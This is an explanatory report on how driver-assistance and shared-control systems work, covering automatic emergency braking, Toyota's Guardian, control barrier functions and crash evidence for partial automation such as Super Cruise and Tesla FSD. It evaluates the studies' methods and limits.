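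The task is harder because pedestrians often appear suddenly or in the dark. PARTS did not find that the effect varied with light, speed limit or any other condition, but it had only about 4,200 crashes involving vehicles with the feature, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The study also included model years back to 2015, so it is weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform.

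AEB is also less effective on heavier vehicles. PARTS found that its effectiveness fell by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds of a vehicle's maximum loaded weight, and that it was lower for full-size pickups. Weight may not be the cause, because pickups also differ from cars in their brakes, their sensors and how people use them. AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes into motorcycles, buses and large trucks than into ordinary cars, although the data included few crashes of some of these kinds.

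Engineering partly explains these differences. PARTS found that AEB prevented fewer crashes in models that had failed NHTSA's earlier track tests, so track performance carries over to the road to some extent.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) is an older machine backup. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car starts to skid or spin, ESC brakes individual wheels to correct its direction and can also cut engine power, while the driver keeps steering.

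In the 2000s, Charles Farmer of IIHS estimated that ESC reduced the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. This is a much larger effect on deaths than anyone has shown for lane departure prevention. The United States has required ESC on new cars since model year 2012. As ESC became standard, Farmer had fewer cars without it to study. PARTS later had the same problem with AEB and modeled its correction for newer cars on his.

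Detection is easier for ESC than for AEB because ESC detects a skid from the car's own motion, without having to recognize a pedestrian or predict what another driver will do. ESC can also brake individual wheels, which even an alert driver can't do with a brake pedal.

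## How do Toyota's Guardian and MIT's parallel autonomy share control?

Electronic stability control corrects a skid while the driver keeps steering, but it does not account for the road or other vehicles. Toyota's Guardian and parallel autonomy, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extend this kind of correction to the road and surrounding traffic. Their software continuously checks the driver's commands and changes them only as much as safety requires. So far, engineers have tested this mainly in simulators and on closed tracks.

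### Blended envelope control

Gill Pratt introduced what Toyota calls blended envelope control at the CES technology show in January 2019. The envelope is the set of motions that would keep the car safe at a given moment, and it changes constantly. On a dry, empty highway it is wide, because the driver can safely brake, accelerate or change lanes. A truck alongside rules out moving toward it, and ice rules out sharp turns. In the speech, published as Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt said drivers feel fully in control most of the time. As they near the edge of the envelope, the software starts to nudge the car back.

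AEB stays off until late and then brakes hard. Envelope control can begin earlier because its first corrections are slight and an unnecessary one does little harm. Starting earlier does mean that drivers will feel more unnecessary corrections.

Pratt took the idea from fighter jets, in which a flight computer treats the position of the pilot's stick as a request and adjusts the control surfaces thousands of times a second to stabilize the aircraft and keep it within safe limits. Toyota acknowledged that this is much harder in a car. A jet's limits depend mainly on its own motion, which instruments can measure, but a car's also depend on everything around it, including things no instrument can measure, such as whether a cyclist is about to turn.

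Pratt's speech described how the system feels to a driver but not how it calculates a correction. MIT researchers had already published one way to calculate it, in work funded by the Toyota Research Institute.

### Choosing the smallest correction

Call the driver's command u_h. It has two parts, a steering angle and an acceleration. Call the command that the car actually carries out u. Minimal intervention means choosing u to

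minimize ‖u − u_h‖²

on condition that the car stays on the road, hits nothing and respects its own physical limits over the next few seconds. The expression is the squared distance between the two commands. If the driver's command is safe, the best choice is u = u_h and the software changes nothing.

Suppose a driver is accelerating at 1 m/s² toward slow traffic, and braking will prevent a crash only at 3 m/s² or more. Braking at 8 m/s² would also be safe, but it is further from what the driver asked for, so the car brakes at 3 m/s². A small swerve might work too. To determine which correction is smaller, engineers have to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking, so the "minimal" correction depends on a design judgment.

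*Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) applied this principle to steering and speed together. Ten times a second, the software plans a path about nine seconds ahead, in 50 steps. It carries out only the first step before planning again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

The plan has to keep the car between the road's edges and outside an ellipse drawn around each of the other vehicles. The ellipses are larger for later moments in the plan, because the vehicles' positions are harder to predict further ahead. Their size also depends on how much collision risk the designers accept.

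The software cannot determine where the driver wants to go, so Schwarting and colleagues gave the driver's current command less weight further along the planned path. The weight falls to 10% half a second ahead. Beyond that, the plan mostly defaults to smooth progress near the middle of the lane. This stops the software from treating every momentary command as a long-term intention. A driver approaching a bend with the wheel still straight would leave the road if nothing changed, but the software can wait to intervene because there is still time to turn.

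### What the MIT tests involved

Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with a person using a real steering wheel and pedals. In one test the driver entered a sharp bend on a racetrack much too fast. The software slowed the car, took it around the bend and accelerated out of it.

A harder test was a left turn across traffic. An aggressive driver accelerated into the intersection while other cars were passing. The software brought the car to a complete stop, waited for a gap and then let the driver merge. With a calmer driver, it made almost no changes, apart from one correction when the driver failed to straighten up during a lane change. It let the calm driver wait at the intersection longer than necessary, although by default it was set to make progress.

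The researchers ran 50 randomly generated versions with deliberately unsafe commands, and none ended in a collision. That is encouraging, but 50 clean runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The simulation also gave the planner the exact positions of the other cars. The tests therefore show that the planner can find a safe path when it has good information, but not whether a real car's sensors could supply that information.

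Schwarting and colleagues planned to move to a real vehicle. MIT had a 2015 Toyota Prius V that Naser, Dorhout and colleagues converted into a research car for parallel autonomy.

### Predicting other road users and the driver

The planner's caution depends heavily on how it predicts other vehicles. In one comparison, Schwarting and colleagues let the driver try to merge in front of another car. The software allowed the merge when it ignored uncertainty about that car's future position, but blocked it when it took the uncertainty into account. Larger uncertainty ellipses prevent more crashes but also block maneuvers that would have ended safely. AEB engineers face the same trade-off between misses and false interventions, and a better way of blending commands does not remove it.

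Researchers disagree about whether the software should try to predict the driver. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, argue against it. Their software checks more than 10,000 possible commands at each moment, discards any that lead to an unsafe state, and picks the remaining one closest to the user's. It doesn't need a model of the user's goal. Twenty people tried it with a simulated race car and a simulated balancing robot, with no set task except to avoid unsafe areas. The software made them safer, and they reported high satisfaction and little frustration.

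But software with no model of the driver can't distinguish someone who has seen the stopped van and is about to brake from someone who hasn't, so it has to either wait until almost the last safe moment or correct both of them. *CARPAL* (2020) describes software that tries to tell them apart. It predicts several paths the driver might take, estimates how confident it should be in them, and then decides whether to intervene. In simulated risky situations based on realistic driving, it caught more emergencies than simpler methods did at the same rate of false alarms. But a confident wrong prediction about the driver would cause the interference that minimal intervention is supposed to avoid.

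### Control barrier functions

Planning nine seconds ahead takes a lot of computing. A control barrier function enforces an envelope with less computing because it uses only the current state. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the basic theory.

Engineers first define a safety margin, h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of the envelope. They then limit how fast it can shrink:

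ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the margin's rate of change, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 40 m may shrink by at most 40 m per second, and a margin of 5 m by at most 5 m per second. The maximum speed at which the car may approach the edge therefore falls as it gets closer. Even if the margin always shrinks at the maximum rate, it never reaches zero.

A car driving straight at a wall is the simplest case. Let h be the gap to the wall and v the speed. The gap shrinks at speed v, so the rule becomes v ≤ αh.

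That would be enough if a driver could set the speed directly. Pedals control acceleration, though, and speed takes time to change. The rule therefore has to apply a second time, to the difference between the permitted speed and the actual speed, αh − v. This difference may not shrink too fast either, which gives

u ≤ α²h − 2αv

With α at 1 per second, this is simply u ≤ h − 2v. Suppose the driver holds a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h). At 60 m from the wall the limit is 20 m/s² of acceleration, far more than an ordinary car can produce, so it has no effect. At 42 m the driver may still accelerate at 2 m/s². At 40 m the limit reaches zero, and from there the software has to start braking if the driver doesn't. If the driver never reacts, the car slows as follows:

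| Time since the limit reached zero | Gap | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 30.3 m | 18.2 m/s | 6.1 m/s² |
| 1 s | 22.1 m | 14.7 m/s | 7.4 m/s² |
| 2 s | 10.8 m | 8.1 m/s | 5.4 m/s² |
| 3 s | 5.0 m | 4.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 5 s | 0.9 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.7 m/s² |

AEB that brakes at 8 m/s² could start braking as late as 25 m from the wall. The barrier function starts braking 15 m earlier, builds up the braking over about a second and stays slightly below 8 m/s². In a real car, engineers would also subtract a few meters from the gap so that the car stopped well short of the wall.

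A driver who starts braking 40 m from the wall and brakes steadily at 6 m/s² never feels a correction and stops almost 7 m away. At a steady 5 m/s², the car would stop exactly at the wall, but the software adds braking after about 0.6 seconds. The software therefore demands more braking than is needed to avoid a crash, and a driver who likes to brake late would notice.

The value of α determines how early and how hard the software brakes. If the driver holds a steady speed, braking begins at a gap of 2v/α and peaks at αv/e, where e is about 2.72. At 30 m/s, an α of 1 would require peak braking of 11 m/s², which ordinary tires can't deliver. Lowering α to 0.7 reduces the peak to 7.7 m/s², but the software then has to start braking 86 m from the wall. On a very slippery road where the car can brake at only 2.9 m/s², even 20 m/s requires an α of about 0.4 and braking that begins about 100 m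 away. To set the envelope correctly, the software needs an estimate of how slippery the road is before anyone brakes hard.

The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the car behaves as the model predicts. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes tests on a heavy truck without its trailer, in which disturbances missing from the model affected the results. The paper's method allows for such disturbances.

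### Keeping a sliding car under control

In MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, Avinash Balachandran of the Toyota Research Institute considers a car's motion in extreme maneuvers even more uncertain than the behavior of other road users, which he agrees is very difficult to predict.

Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, worked on that problem. Most of them are at the Toyota Research Institute. Their safety margin has nothing to do with obstacles. It depends on the sideslip angle β, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is going, and on the yaw rate r, which is how fast the car is rotating:

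h = d − (aβ² + bβr + cr²)

The constants a, b, c and d define an ellipse inside which a sliding car can still be brought back under control, while well outside it the car spins whatever anyone does. As in the wall example, the rule has to be applied twice before the driver's controls appear in it. The software then finds the steering and engine torque that satisfy the rule and are closest to the driver's commands.

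The researchers tested this with a human driver in a research car on a closed course. The car has electric motors in its wheels and steers at both ends, which lets it imitate a car on a slippery surface. The driver drifted in circles and figure eights, deliberately keeping the car sliding. While the drift was stable, the software left the driver's commands almost unchanged. Near the edge of the ellipse, it cut the torque and added countersteer, meaning steering in the direction of the slide. The largest steering correction equaled almost a full turn of the steering wheel.

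In one two-second stretch, the driver applied too much power and too little countersteer. The software corrected both, and the sideslip angle stayed within about 41 degrees. The software then went back to following the driver. When Dallas and colleagues ran the driver's original commands in a simulation, the car spun.

This is good evidence that the method can keep a real car close to its limits without taking over completely. The evidence that the driver would otherwise have spun is weaker, because it comes from the same model that the software uses. The course also had no traffic, and the program allowed small breaches of the safety rule when it couldn't find a command that satisfied the rule.

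Dallas and colleagues' barrier function took less than 50 microseconds on average to calculate a correction, while the MIT planner sometimes took 65 milliseconds. This comparison overstates the barrier function's advantage, since the MIT planner also had to deal with traffic and ran on a laptop processor. Still, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) also give lower computing demands as a reason for using barrier functions, and speed matters if the software must run on the modest computers in ordinary cars. Finding a suitable h is harder, since it is obvious for a wall but has no simple formula for a busy intersection.

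### Going left or right

Obstacles also make the nearest safe command harder to find. A car heading for a stopped van may be able to pass safely on the left or the right, but a path halfway between the two hits the van. The set of safe options is therefore non-convex, and methods that search it by gradual adjustment can get stuck on the wrong side.

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) add yes-or-no variables that record which side of each obstacle to pass on. They also calculate beforehand every state from which a safe next move will always exist, even under disturbances up to a certain size. The software then only has to keep the next step within those states, which takes less than two milliseconds.

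They tested it on 66 people, in what they describe as one of the largest studies of shared control. Participants used a joystick to steer a small simulated robot, rather than a car, through a maze, once with the software's help and once without. Nobody crashed when the software was on. Participants also finished faster with it, found the task less demanding and felt that the robot followed their actions more accurately, even though the software sometimes overrode them. Some took shorter, riskier routes because they expected the software to protect them.

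In a second test, a user guided a robot arm holding a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide without hitting the walls in any of five trials. In both tests, the obstacles stayed still and the software had an exact map of them. The guarantee holds under those conditions, but traffic does not meet them.

### When the driver resists or misunderstands

A driver who turns the steering wheel and gets less of a turn than expected may turn it further, which gives the software a larger command to correct. Once the danger has passed, the software goes back to following the driver, who may be holding the wheel at the wrong angle by then. None of the published tests measured how often this happens with ordinary drivers who don't know a correction is coming.

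Letting the driver feel the correction is one way to reduce the confusion. Bhardwaj (2019) had 11 people drive a simulated car around obstacles under three arrangements. In one, the driver pressed a button to take over from the software. In another, the software took over when it predicted a collision. The third was haptic shared control, in which the driver and the software both act on the steering wheel, so the driver can feel the software's push and the software can detect the driver's. The driver can then give way to a correction or resist it. But if the software is weak enough for a person to overpower, it can't always prevent a crash, and if it is stronger, the driver may be unable to override its mistakes.

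The timing of a correction also matters, because a sudden one can startle the driver into doing the wrong thing. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes work by Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute on software for racing drivers that aims to prevent accidents without surprising the driver at the last instant.

### Guardian from 2017 to 2019

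In March 2017 the Toyota Research Institute expected it could probably deploy Guardian sooner and more widely than Chauffeur. Guardian could not yet intervene. According to MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, Toyota was only testing whether software could recognize a hazard and tell whether the driver had noticed it.

Later that year, Guardian took control of a car on a closed course. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur Autonomous Vehicle* describes two staged emergencies. In the first, the driver closed their eyes before a bend, and Guardian steered the car around it. In the second, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing debris on the road, and Guardian steered around it and kept control until the driver could take over again. The car had a second steering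 wheel and set of pedals on the passenger side, which the engineers used to study how best to pass control back and forth.

These demonstrations don't fit Pratt's later description of a seamless blend. A sleeping driver has no intentions for Guardian to blend with, so the system has to drive by itself for a while and then hand the car back to someone who has only just woken up. For those few seconds, a machine-backup design needs the same kind of handover as automation that relies on a human backup.

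The example Toyota publicized most was a real crash. In the summer of 2018, one of its test cars was in the left lane of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area when three cars crashed around it. A person was driving with the automation off, but the sensors were recording. Nobody was hurt. Engineers used the recording to build a simulation, developed Guardian's response in it, and then re-created the scene on a test track with real vehicles and a soft dummy car. Guardian avoided the collision by accelerating away, which automatic emergency braking (AEB) cannot do. In another track test, a car pulled out too suddenly for braking alone to prevent a collision, and Guardian swerved into the next lane and back.

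Pratt believed that Guardian could have prevented the Interstate 80 crash or made it less severe. The track test shows that the car could physically have accelerated away. It doesn't show that Guardian would have triggered that response in time in the actual crash, because the engineers had used that crash to develop the response.

### What reached production

In January 2019 Pratt said that Guardian would be available "in the 2020s", according to The Asian Age's *Toyota's safety technology guardian to be available in the 2020s*. He added that a car with Guardian could drive itself if it had to. A full Guardian therefore needs much of the equipment and software of a driverless car, which helps explain why it has taken so long. That December Toyota said it needed breakthroughs in performance relative to hardware cost before it could put such systems in large numbers of vehicles. Performance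 is also a problem. In MIT's account, Balachandran says getting a system to work 90% of the time is relatively easy, but going from there to 100% is very hard.

The research has continued, often under other names. In October 2023, journalists drove the institute's research car at a California racetrack, where software helped them learn to control a slide on simulated ice. The Toyota Research Institute (2023) presented this as "Shared Autonomy", part of the Human Interactive Driving program. Its paper *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024) combines a safety envelope with predictive control.

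Guardian has not reached production. Toyota's current driver assistance package, Safety Sense 4.0, includes AEB with pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention and Proactive Driving Assist (Toyota, 2026). When Toyota began selling the e-Palette in September 2025, its announcement mentioned redundant systems but not the Guardian check the company had once planned.

Proactive Driving Assist is the closest of these features to blended control. According to Toyota Times, the company's news site, it steers slightly away from pedestrians and cyclists, helps with steering within a lane, and slows the car gently behind other vehicles or before a turn at traffic lights. Like envelope control, it acts early and lightly. But according to a Toyota owner's manual, it can cancel its help when the driver presses either pedal or turns the wheel firmly, whereas Guardian's envelope control would keep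 resisting a driver who pushed toward danger. Proactive Driving Assist is therefore less likely to interfere when the driver is right, but it leaves serious driver errors to AEB.

Toyota has not sold cars with Guardian, so there are no field data on how many crashes it prevents or causes. Results for AEB and lane departure prevention can't substitute for such data, because those systems act in far fewer situations and mostly don't blend their commands with the driver's.

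## Does partial automation watched by a driver prevent crashes?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane departure prevention already prevent. The most careful independent studies cover Nissans and BMWs from the 2010s, and they provide no good evidence that the automation adds safety. Tesla's figures for its recent software look far better, but drivers choose when to turn that software on, which could account for much of the difference.

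Partial automation has been on sale for more than a decade, so unlike Toyota's Guardian, it has a safety record on public roads. Researchers can compare cars that have the feature with cars that don't, whether or not anyone was using it, or they can compare miles driven with the feature on and off. Comparing cars dilutes any effect, because most owners use the feature for a small share of their miles. Comparing miles avoids this problem, but the results also depend on when drivers choose to turn the feature on. Most independent research compares cars, while the most favorable figures come from comparing miles.

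### Insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs

In 2021 HLDI studied claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues. Those with AEB and forward collision warning had 8% fewer property damage liability claims than those without, according to IIHS. Neither adaptive cruise control (ACC) nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought a further reduction. Collision claims changed little with any of the features.

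For BMW and Mini vehicles from model years 2013–17, automatic emergency braking with warning reduced property damage claims by 13% and collision claims by 7%. Vehicles that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property damage claims. Adding Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's partial automation system, brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Some or all of the step from 13% to 25% may come from better software backing up the driver, rather than from ACC. In *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for IIHS, Cicchino (2024) found that the BMWs with ACC also had better AEB. It combined radar with a camera and worked over a wider range of speeds, while the AEB on BMWs without ACC relied on radar alone and, on some models, worked only up to 35 mph.

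HLDI had been more optimistic two years earlier. In its December 2019 bulletin, *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses*, it wrote that early evidence indicated ProPILOT was preventing crashes. Property damage claims were 12% lower with ProPILOT, after accounting for the car's other features, although the confidence interval ran from a 23% reduction to a 1% increase. Claims under personal injury protection, which covers people in the insured car regardless of fault, were lower by a statistically significant 28%.

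Only about 2% of the insured time in the study, or roughly 9,000 vehicle years, came from cars with ProPILOT. HLDI also ran 15 separate analyses for each feature, so one or two significant results could easily arise by chance. It warned that crediting lane centering with the benefit might be premature. In 2021, HLDI added another model year and more claims, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

A 2017 HLDI study found 13% fewer collision claims for the Tesla Model S after a software update introduced Autopilot. The same round of updates added other features, including side-collision avoidance, so HLDI could not tell which features accounted for the drop.

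### Checking the Nissan result on slow roads

Insurance claims don't show where a crash happened, so the many claims for parking-lot dents could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino looked for that benefit in police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, using odometer readings to estimate mileage. She included only rear-end and lane departure crashes, and looked first at freeways and other limited-access roads, where drivers use partial automation most.

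Rear-end crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with AEB and forward collision warning than for Rogues with no front crash prevention, 54% lower for those that also had ACC, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT. If these figures are taken at face value, ProPILOT would have prevented about a quarter of the rear-end crashes that remained after AEB.

Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT there, and below 37 mph its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If ProPILOT itself was preventing the crashes, the advantage should have shrunk on these roads. The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the matching crash avoidance feature.

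| Crash type | Comparison cars | Limited-access roads | Roads at 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | AEB and warning only | 26% lower (0% to 45%) | 43% lower (20% to 59%) |
| Lane departure | Lane departure warning and prevention only | 25% lower (0% to 44%) | 31% lower (7% to 49%) |

The advantage was at least as large where drivers had little reason to switch the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain most of it.

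Better headlights may explain part of the gap. Rogues of that period had headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The gap in lane departures was also widest in the dark, at 43% on limited-access roads. But other IIHS research found that better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't explain the whole gap. They should also matter less in rear-end crashes, because the vehicle ahead has taillights.

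The buyers may also have differed, as with the well-equipped Mazdas, because in 2018 ProPILOT was an option only on the most expensive Rogue. Cicchino concluded that the cause was unknown.

She acknowledged that her check was limited because the odometer readings gave total mileage, not mileage on each type of road. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on freeways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the analysis would have understated any benefit on freeways. But this could explain the whole 43% gap only if the share of their driving done on slow roads was 43% smaller than other owners' share, which seems too large a difference.

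Dividing the freeway result for rear-end crashes by the slow-road result removes whatever affects both equally. By this rough estimate, the crash rate is about 30% higher with ProPILOT, but the interval runs from roughly 17% lower to twice as high. The Nissan data therefore don't support a benefit, but they don't rule out a modest one, or some harm.

For the BMWs, Cicchino left out rear-end crashes because of the difference in AEB. Lane departure crashes were 11% less common with Driving Assistant Plus than with lane departure prevention alone, with an interval from 32% lower to 17% higher. (IIHS's news release gives a 44% reduction in lane departures for Rogues with ProPILOT, compared with unequipped cars, but Cicchino's paper gives 34%.)

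### Lane centering across nine carmakers

The January 2025 study by PARTS, which used a much larger dataset, found a similar result for lane centering. Vehicles with lane centering, lane departure warning and lane departure prevention had 4% fewer single-vehicle road departures than vehicles with none of the three (interval 1% to 8%). That is no better than the 5% reduction for vehicles with warning and prevention but not lane centering.

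If lane centering greatly reduced road departures across the fleet, a study this large should have detected it. The reduction for cars with lane centering was also smallest where the speed limit was 65 mph or more, although those roads suit the feature best. PARTS called its speed-limit results unintuitive and could not explain them.

### How low use hides a benefit

Even a very effective system will look weak in data like these if people rarely use it. In one field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. Individual drivers used it for anywhere from 0.2% to 65% of those miles.

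Partial automation can also affect only some crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstates. If the software halved these crashes whenever it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their interstate miles, it would prevent 10% of these crashes and 0.6% of all crashes. HLDI could not have detected a 0.6% reduction, since its 2019 estimate of ProPILOT's effect on collision claims ranged from a 9% reduction to a 7% increase. Cicchino's interval for BMW also easily includes a 10% reduction.

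GM's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had the same crash avoidance features without it, and found no detectable difference in crash risk. GM paid for the study, and some GM employees co-wrote it.

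Researchers found only 11 relevant crashes in 12 states involving cars with Super Cruise on compatible highways. GM could establish whether the system was on for eight of them, and it was on in one. Owners used Super Cruise for about 18% of their driving on such roads, so if the system made no difference, it would be expected to be on in one or two of the eight crashes. The result would probably be similar if the system were somewhat better or worse than a driver alone. Leslie and colleagues calculated that if Super Cruise reduced crashes by 20% and drivers used it for 20% of their miles, crashes across the fleet would fall by only 4%. Detecting that reduction reliably could take about 14,500 crashes.

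### Super Cruise with the system on

Data sent remotely by cars let researchers isolate the miles driven with a system on. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues) covers 5,829 Super Cruise vehicles over 10 months. Drivers covered 2.8 million miles with the system on, and no car sent an automatic crash notification in those miles.

This clean record is weak evidence that the system prevents crashes. Tesla's figures for manual highway driving, discussed below, show about 0.21 airbag-level crashes per million miles. If the notifications cover crashes of similar severity, 2.8 million miles of ordinary driving would produce 0.6 crashes on average. A system with no effect would therefore have a better than even chance of the same record.

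The braking data are more informative. LeBlanc and colleagues compared the same vehicles on the same stretches of road at similar times, with Super Cruise on and off. In typical free-flowing traffic, braking harder than 2.6 m/s² was 37% less frequent with the system on. This suggests that the software keeps a better distance or speed, which could prevent some crashes. But a count of hard braking misses the worst failure of a human-backup design, in which neither the software nor the driver brakes.

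GM customers have now driven a billion miles with Super Cruise. Ordinary highway driving would produce about 200 airbag-level crashes over that distance, enough to measure a crash rate reasonably well. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions a claim of zero at-fault crashes in 700 million Super Cruise miles. But that count leaves out every crash blamed on someone else, so it can't be compared with an ordinary crash rate.

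### What Tesla's figures show

Tesla has published the strongest evidence in favor of partial automation. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, but it works on city streets as well as highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually with AEB and other active safety features. The table gives major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or similar restraint, in North America from January to October 2025.

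| Type of road | FSD, per million miles | Manual with active safety, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

This is close to a direct comparison of the two designs, since drivers in one group supervised software, and software backed up drivers in the other. FSD drivers had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, which is enough data to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap. Tesla spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. An audit like this can confirm that Tesla counted the collisions correctly, but not that the two groups drove in similar conditions.

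Tesla's advertised figures are a less suitable comparison. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, reports that Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. But Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that manually driven Teslas with active safety features go about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, which reduces the difference to about 2.4 times.

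Much of the eightfold figure therefore comes from comparing Teslas with other cars. Koopman points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old. Many cars also lack AEB. Tesla estimates the US average from crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed, including some in which no airbag deployed. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that a May 2026 Reuters investigation found these statistics inflated by a factor of three.

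Road type explains a little more of the difference. Highways have fewer crashes per mile, and they accounted for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. Without adjusting for road type, the rate of major collisions in the 2025 data was 61% lower with FSD. If the manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads as the FSD drivers, they would have had about 750 major collisions over the same distance, compared with 382 for FSD, which is 49% lower. According to Cicchino, Goodall made a similar correction to Tesla's older Autopilot figures in 2024 and also found a smaller gap than the company had reported.

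### Easy miles

A reduction of about half would still be a very large benefit if FSD caused it. The main reason to doubt that it did is that drivers can choose to use FSD in easier conditions within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million highway miles, 90 million of them in easy conditions with 0.1 crashes per million miles. The other 10 million are in heavy rain, roadworks or dense traffic, where the crash rate is five times as high. Drivers use the automation for half of the easy miles and none of the hard ones, and it has no effect on safety.

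| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 45 million, all easy | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| Automation off | 45 million easy, 10 million hard | 9.5 | 0.17 |

The automation appears to reduce crashes by 42%, close to Tesla's highway figure, although it prevents none.

Drivers do behave somewhat like this. LeBlanc and colleagues found that the odds of having Super Cruise on were about twice as high in free-flowing traffic as in half-congested traffic, and 1.7 times as high in dry weather as in moderate rain. The software adds to the effect when it hands over control in difficult conditions. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. The driver then drives the dangerous stretch, and any crash there counts as a manual-driving crash unless it happens almost immediately after the handover.

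Changes over time give some evidence of how much of the gap is due to FSD itself. On urban collector roads, the FSD rate fell from 0.67 major collisions per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, while the manual rate hardly changed. On local roads, FSD was no better than manual driving in 2024, based on only 14 FSD collisions, but was 40% better in 2025. If the gap came only from drivers' choices, and those choices had stayed the same, it should already have existed in 2024. Tesla released a major new version of FSD at the end of 2024, so better software may well have prevented crashes. But FSD mileage also grew about 4.5 times, and the new users and trips may have differed from the earlier ones.

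There was no such improvement on highways. The FSD rate was 53% below the manual rate in 2024 and 45% below it in 2025, a change small enough to be due to chance. This pattern could arise if drivers consistently preferred to use FSD on easy miles, or if the software was already good on highways.

Tesla's European figures have the same limitation. EVWire (2026) reports that from April 10 to July 26, 2026, FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles in five countries, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million miles. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine, a gap too large to be luck. According to zecar, Tesla counted both groups only from the date each country approved FSD, so the places and dates match, but drivers still decided when to use FSD.

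### Drivers, cars and crashes after a takeover

People who use FSD may also be older, richer or more interested in how the system works than other Tesla drivers, and early users may be unusually attentive, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) warns. Tesla's comparison limits FSD to cars with Hardware 4, a recent onboard computer, but defines the manual group only as Teslas with active safety features. If the manual group includes older cars, some of the difference may come from the cars.

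Crashes after a takeover are hard to classify as FSD or manual driving. Suppose FSD drifts toward a barrier, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits another vehicle eight seconds later. Tesla counts a collision against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, so this one would count as manual driving. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was on within the 30 seconds before it.

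Koopman is right that the shorter window favors FSD, but this probably can't explain most of the gap. To eliminate the 49% reduction, about 370 more FSD collisions would have to fall between five and 30 seconds after the system went off, nearly as many as all the FSD collisions Tesla counted. A 30-second window also includes crashes unrelated to the software, such as one that happens after a driver has left the highway and switched FSD off as usual.

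Koopman also objects that Tesla may never receive data from the most violent crashes, because they destroy the equipment that sends it. Missing those crashes would make Teslas look better against the US average. The missing data matters less when comparing Teslas using FSD with other Teslas, which lose data in the same way, unless FSD crashes tend to be more violent.

### Lemonade's discount

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade (2026) announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when FSD was on. The discount began in Arizona, and Lemonade planned to expand it to Oregon in February, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). An insurer that sets its prices too low loses money, so the offer shows that Lemonade takes the reduction in risk seriously.

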